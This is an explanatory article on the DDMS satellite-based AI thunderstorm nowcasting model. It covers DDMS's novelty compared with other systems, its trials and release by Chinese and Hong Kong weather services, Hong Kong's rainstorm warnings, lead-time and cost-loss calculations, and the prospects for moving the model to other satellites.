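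A fair ranking would need to test every system on the same storms, with the same threshold and scoring window. SATcast and DDMS would be the easiest pair to compare, since both use the same channel of the same satellite. Researchers could average the DDMS forecasts onto SATcast's coarser grid and score both systems for hours one to four on data from autumn 2022, which probably wasn't used to train either system. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

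### What was new in DDMS

None of the main features of DDMS is unique on its own. The Scripps model also has 15-minute intervals, and Stormscope and DOP+ have shorter ones. Chen and colleagues tested SATcast on a region of about 29 million square kilometers, nearly 50% larger than the area DDMS covers. Kimpara and colleagues, however, understate DDMS's coverage when they list it among systems for areas no larger than the contiguous United States, about 8 million square kilometers.

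DDMS stands out more for covering a large area in fine detail. SATcast divides its region into about 41,000 cells and forecasts each once an hour. DDMS forecasts 934,400 pixels four times an hour, or about 90 times as many values per hour. The difference matters because a coarse hourly map can show a cluster of thunderstorms but rarely the individual storms in it.

Maps of storm clouds are also less common than forecast images. SATcast, the Scripps model and DOP+ leave the user to decide which cold clouds are storms. The 2021 network for Himawari-8 images forecast storms directly, but only up to two hours ahead. DDMS extended this kind of map to four hours and used labels drawn by experts, so it didn't need radar to define a storm.

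The DDMS preprint appeared in April 2024, ten months before the SATcast preprint and more than a year and a half before the Observatory launched its products. At that time, DDMS may well have been the first AI system to map storm clouds four hours ahead at such fine intervals over a whole region, using only satellite images. HKUST made its broader claim in January 2026, when SATcast and the Observatory's models could already forecast further ahead.

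## Testing and use by weather services

The China Meteorological Administration and the Hong Kong Observatory were both testing DDMS when HKUST presented it in January 2026, Wu reported. Zhou wrote that both agencies were working to incorporate it into their forecasts. According to The Standard, the team expected this to take at least several months at the Observatory and planned to refine the model with the Observatory's data before the summer. The Observatory and HKUST also planned to combine DDMS with radar forecasts.

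A full training run takes about 30 days on the team's original hardware, so there was time for perhaps only four before June. Adjusting the existing network with a smaller set of local data would be much quicker.

### From trials to an official release

DDMS was apparently still in trials when the rainy season began. On June 5, *Unclouding the rainfall mystery* (Wu, 2026) again described both weather services as testing it. In August, Phoenix TV repeated the claim that DDMS can forecast thunderstorms four hours ahead, but didn't mention any use in daily forecasting.

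In June, Zhao and Luo (2026) reported in *国内首个24小时台风快速增强预报模型上线* that China's National Meteorological Center and the Observatory had started using another AI model, which forecasts the rapid strengthening of typhoons 24 hours ahead. The Shenzhen research institute that built the model announced its adoption. The lack of a similar announcement for DDMS suggests that neither service had adopted it by then, though either could have used it without publicizing it.

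On October 29, 2026, China released two AI models for extreme weather at a conference for users of its Fengyun satellites. One interprets typhoon images. It combines more than 20 satellite products and writes a report on the storm within 27 seconds, using a large language model, according to Xinhua. It has no apparent connection with DDMS.

The other model, which warns of severe convection, is almost certainly DDMS or a model developed directly from it. Like DDMS, it takes two hours of input and produces four hours of output. China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026) also links it to a study published in PNAS in 2025, the year the DDMS paper appeared there. Science and Technology Daily's *首批风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布* (2026) describes its main innovation as separating the movement of large cloud systems from the local growth and decay of small ones. DDMS makes the same separation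 between its first forecast and the residual. None of these reports uses the name DDMS, and the released model may differ from the published one.

An official release makes it easier for forecasters to use the model, but the reports don't include its CSI, its false alarm ratio, or the number of forecasting offices that use it. Neither weather service appears to have published results from its trials. One summer would provide plenty of forecasts to evaluate, since a system that makes one every 15 minutes produces 11,808 from May through August.

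Han Bowei, an engineer at the National Satellite Meteorological Center, told China Daily that the model can predict the "occurrence, development and intensity" of severe convection four hours ahead. The published version of DDMS doesn't grade storms by intensity, so either the agency has added this or Han was speaking loosely. Han also said that all of the two models' conclusions "can be verified". Forecasters can check the typhoon model's report immediately because it shows the images each conclusion is based on. They can't check a four-hour forecast until the four hours have passed, so they need a record of how often earlier forecasts were right.

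Companies may adopt DDMS separately from the weather services. Wu reported in January that an HKUST startup was selling custom versions and that insurers, power stations and a Vietnamese ride-hailing firm had shown interest, but this is not evidence that any company has used the system successfully.

### How the Observatory forecasts heavy rain now

The Observatory's older forecasting system, SWIRLS (Short-range Warning of Intense Rainstorms in Localised Systems), has been in operation since 1999. It extrapolates the movement of rain between two radar images taken six minutes apart. If it overestimates that movement by half a kilometer, its speed estimate is 5 kilometers an hour too high. After two hours, the forecast rain is 10 kilometers out of place, in a territory about 50 kilometers wide.

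In March 2026, six AI rainfall models were running alongside this extrapolation method, according to Lee and colleagues. The Observatory developed some of its AI methods with universities. The first models it developed with HKUST learned from seven years of Hong Kong radar images. The Observatory also takes other researchers' published models, retrains them on its own radar data, and adjusts and tests them.

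DDMS is harder to adopt in this way because its inputs and outputs are satellite images. Retraining it on radar would make it a different system and lose the coverage over the sea that makes satellite images attractive. DDMS is unlikely to be one of the six models, since it doesn't forecast rainfall and was still on trial in June. The Observatory also doubts that models trained only on satellite images can warn of severe storms, and it has its own eight-hour forecasts for weather services in the region.

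Forecasters still have to judge which program's forecast to believe. For example, if SWIRLS predicts that a rain band will cross the city while several AI models predict that it will weaken offshore, a forecaster can check the latest radar images to see whether the band is weakening. Local experience also helps, because hills and coastlines affect where rain develops.

According to Wu's June article, forecasters in Hong Kong can already predict fairly accurately, one to three hours ahead, how much rain small convective storms will bring to a particular place. DDMS would therefore help most in the fourth hour and with storms approaching from outside radar coverage. A forecaster could use its map to decide which distant cloud systems to watch, then rely more on radar as those systems get closer.

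Su said in the same article that the team might reduce the smallest scale DDMS observes from four kilometers to 100 meters or less. Infrared cameras like those on today's geostationary satellites can't capture that much detail. Because light diffracts, a telescope 36,000 kilometers up would need a mirror nearly five meters wide to resolve 100 meters at a wavelength of 10.8 micrometers. The team would need other data, such as radar, for at least part of the area. Su also wants to add lightning, wind and more cases of extreme weather to the training data, which seems more practical.

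### Amber, red and black warnings

Hong Kong has three rainstorm warnings. The Observatory issues them when heavy rain has fallen or is likely to fall generally over the territory, and it expects the rain to continue:

| Warning | Rain in an hour |
|---|---|
| Amber | More than 30 mm |
| Red | More than 50 mm |
| Black | More than 70 mm |

Seventy millimeters of rain over Hong Kong's roughly 1,100 square kilometers is 77 million cubic meters of water. Rain that has already fallen counts toward the warning thresholds, so a warning can come with little or no notice.

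In the summer of 2025, the Observatory issued four black warnings within eight days and a fifth within a month of the first. Zhou also reported 16 red warnings that year, and both totals were records.

Forecasting which warning will be needed is difficult even with radar. Under the usual formula for converting radar echoes to rain, steady rates of 30, 50 and 70 millimeters an hour correspond to about 47, 50 and 53 dBZ. An error of 5 dBZ can therefore make rain at the amber warning level look almost like rain at the black level. At best, forecasters can learn from DDMS that a warning may be needed, but not which color.

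Hong Kong normally suspends classes if a red or black rainstorm warning is in force before the school day starts, but schools stay open under an amber warning. The Standard reported that the Observatory faced a backlash in May 2026 after students got soaked under an amber warning. A map showing storm clouds over the city at eight that morning would not have been enough to decide whether to close the schools.

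### How much of the four hours is left

The four hours start at the time of the last satellite image, before anyone has a forecast to act on. The camera has to finish its scan. Then the weather service has to receive and process the image, run DDMS and have a forecaster look at the result. Here is a rough budget in which the times for processing and review are assumptions:

| Step | Minutes | Left of the four hours |
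|---|---|---|
| Complete the scan | 15 | 3 h 45 min |
| Receive and process the image | 5 | 3 h 40 min |
| Run DDMS | 8 | 3 h 32 min |
| Forecaster's review | 10 | 3 h 22 min |

A user who looks just before the next forecast arrives has 3 hours and 7 minutes of the current forecast left, 15 minutes less than when it arrived. Scanning only the China region could save about 10 minutes, and faster computers could shorten the forecast run.

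The 38-minute delay matters much more for storms that DDMS detects late. If a storm first appears in the two-hour forecast, people have 82 minutes to prepare, and if it first appears in the one-hour forecast, they have only 22. Radar systems that scan every six minutes have an advantage for these storms. DDMS misses more than half of the storm pixels in most months, so many storms will probably get less than the full 3 hours and 22 minutes of warning, and some will get none.

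Suppose school officials have to decide at 5:30 in the morning whether classes can start at eight. The latest forecast they could use would be ready at 5:23, based on an image from 4:45. DDMS would have to forecast the storm 3 hours and 15 minutes ahead, when its mistakes are most common.

DDMS forecasts are also too short for planning fuel on longer flights. If an airline decides how much fuel to load an hour before departure, a forecast that is useful for 3 hours and 22 minutes covers the arrival of flights of up to about 2 hours and 20 minutes. It would cover a flight to Hong Kong from Taipei, but not one from Singapore, which takes about four hours. DDMS could still help controllers plan for delays while the flight from Singapore is in the air.

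### When a forecast is worth acting on

A precaution is worthwhile if it prevents more damage, on average, than it costs. Let $C$ be its cost, $L$ the loss it prevents if a storm comes, and $p$ the chance that a storm comes after a warning. People should act if

$$pL > C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{C}{L} < p.$$

*Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* (June 2025 version) reports a false alarm ratio of 40% in the best month. This makes $p$ 60%, so a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than 60% of the loss it prevents. In the worst month the ratio is 58%, which lowers the limit to 42%.

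Suppose each of three precautions would prevent a loss of 10,000 dollars if a storm comes. These are the net gains over 100 warnings, with invented costs:

| Precaution | Cost each time | 40% false alarms | 58% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the drains around a building | 1,000 | +500,000 | +320,000 |
| Move an outdoor event indoors | 5,000 | +100,000 | −80,000 |
| Close a worksite for half a day | 8,000 | −200,000 | −380,000 |

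Clearing the drains is worthwhile in both cases, because the 40 or 58 wasted trips cost little compared with the damage prevented. Closing the worksite loses money even in the best month. Moving the event is worthwhile only when DDMS gives few false alarms, so the organizer would need to know the false alarm ratio for that season and lead time.

In the earlier example with storms on 5% of the map, the forecast marks 85 of 2,000 pixels and misses 50 storm pixels among the other 1,915. The chance of a storm is therefore about 59% in a marked place and 2.6% in an unmarked one. A precaution that costs less than 2.6% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking everywhere, and one that costs more than about 59% isn't worth taking even where the map shows a storm. The forecast can improve decisions only about precautions whose cost falls between these limits.

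This calculation is too optimistic for floods. The false alarm ratio counts a forecast as correct if the detector later finds storm cloud there, but most storm clouds don't cause a flood. If only one in ten of the correctly forecast clouds brings damaging rain, the chance of damage after a warning is 6% rather than 60%. Clearing the drains after each of 100 warnings would then cost 100,000 dollars and prevent 60,000 dollars of damage. The crews would need a cheaper precaution, such as checking that the pumps work, or a second forecast that includes rainfall.

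However, the 40% false alarm ratio is for individual pixels, and a drainage department only needs to know which district to send a crew to. The ratio for a whole district could be considerably lower.

Loading extra fuel is among the cheaper precautions an airline can take. As a rule of thumb, an airliner burns about 3% of any extra fuel per hour to carry it, so taking another tonne on a two-hour flight uses about 60 kilograms. Landing at another airport because the plane lacks the fuel to wait for a storm to pass costs far more. Canceling the flight is much harder to justify on an uncertain forecast than adding fuel.

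Evacuation is expensive, and people may ignore the next order if the last one was unnecessary. Officials could open shelters and call in bus drivers when the four-hour map shows a storm, then move people only if radar and rain gauges confirm the danger. Waiting works only if enough time remains to evacuate. If a later forecast is right nine times out of ten, even the 8,000-dollar precaution in the table gains 100,000 dollars over 100 warnings.

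More lead time would not have been enough for some disasters. In 2024, part of the highway between Meizhou and Dabu in Guangdong collapsed after prolonged heavy rain, killing 52 people, according to Wu's June article. A map of storm clouds doesn't show how much water has already soaked into a slope, so officials would need measurements of past rain and of the ground to know which road to close.

### Using DDMS with other satellites

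HKUST quotes Su as saying that the algorithm "can be applied to data from different satellites", but The Standard describes this as something the researchers hope to achieve eventually. The published tests use only data from the FengYun-4A satellite.

FengYun-4A's regular service ended in March 2024, before the trials reported in January 2026, so any live DDMS forecasts in 2026 almost certainly used a newer satellite. The reports on the October release mention only "Fengyun-4", the name of the whole series. The China Meteorological Administration has probably already moved the method to FengYun-4B, but no one seems to have published scores for it on that satellite.

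FengYun-4B should be the easiest case. It took over FengYun-4A's position at about 105° east, so it views China from nearly the same angle, and its camera also measures radiation at around 10.8 micrometers. Engineers have to take this data from channel 13 instead of 12, because the newer camera has an extra water vapor channel. They also need to check the calibration, though a constant error is easy to correct. If the new camera reads storm tops 2 K too warm, for example, a cloud at 209 K appears to be at 211 K and no longer meets the simple 210 K rule.

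FengYun-4C, the next satellite in the series, launched on December 27, 2025, according to a photo caption in Xinhua's *Китай представил первую партию моделей ИИ для прогнозирования экстремальных погодных явлений* (2026). China released data products from it at the October conference. It has produced less than a year of images, compared with the four years that DDMS learned from, so the team would have to start from a network trained on the older satellites.

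DDMS would need more changes to work with another country's satellite. Japan's Himawari satellites take an image every 10 minutes, but DDMS was trained on images 15 minutes apart. A storm moving at 40 kilometers an hour travels 6.7 kilometers in 10 minutes, but DDMS would treat it as moving at 27 kilometers an hour. Its 16 forecast images would also cover only 2 hours and 40 minutes instead of four hours. Using every third image would make the interval 30 minutes, which is too long. The team would have to estimate images at the missing times or retrain the network.

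The viewing angle also matters because Himawari, above about 141° east, views western China from far to one side. A cloud top 14 kilometers high over Chengdu appears about 19 kilometers from its true position in Himawari images, and 10 kilometers away in a different direction in FengYun-4A images. The pixels also have different shapes. Redrawing the images on a common map would solve part of the problem, but it can't recover the side of a tall cloud that was hidden from the satellite.

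Full retraining would need several years of images and a lot of computing. Himawari's infrared pixels are about two kilometers wide, half the width of FengYun-4A's, so the same area contains four times as many. With images every 10 minutes, a six-hour sequence also has 36 images instead of 24. The network would process six times as much data, and training on eight cards would take about 180 days instead of 30 if the time grew in proportion. Averaging the pixels to four kilometers would avoid most of the increase but lose the finer detail.

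The storm detector learned from clouds that people marked by hand on FengYun-4A images. It may work on similar images after a small correction, but for a very different camera or climate, experts would have to mark at least some new images to test it, and probably more to retrain it.

Some evidence suggests that models can be adapted from one satellite to another. AIRCAS (2026), a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a method that transfers what a model learned from Himawari-8 to FengYun-4A to estimate sunlight at the ground. That is easier than forecasting thunderstorms because it doesn't require predicting how clouds will develop. The Scripps system described by CW3E uses a diffusion model to forecast Meteosat images, so the general approach isn't limited to FengYun-4A. But the Scripps team built its system for Meteosat, and its results don't show that DDMS would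 work with that satellite's images.

FengYun satellites above 105° east already observe some countries outside the likely DDMS map. One is Indonesia, which lies more directly below the satellites than Beijing does. Forecasts for Bali would therefore require a larger map and tests on tropical storms, but not a different satellite. According to Xinhua, China makes FengYun data available to 141 countries and regions, so weather services there could run such tests themselves.
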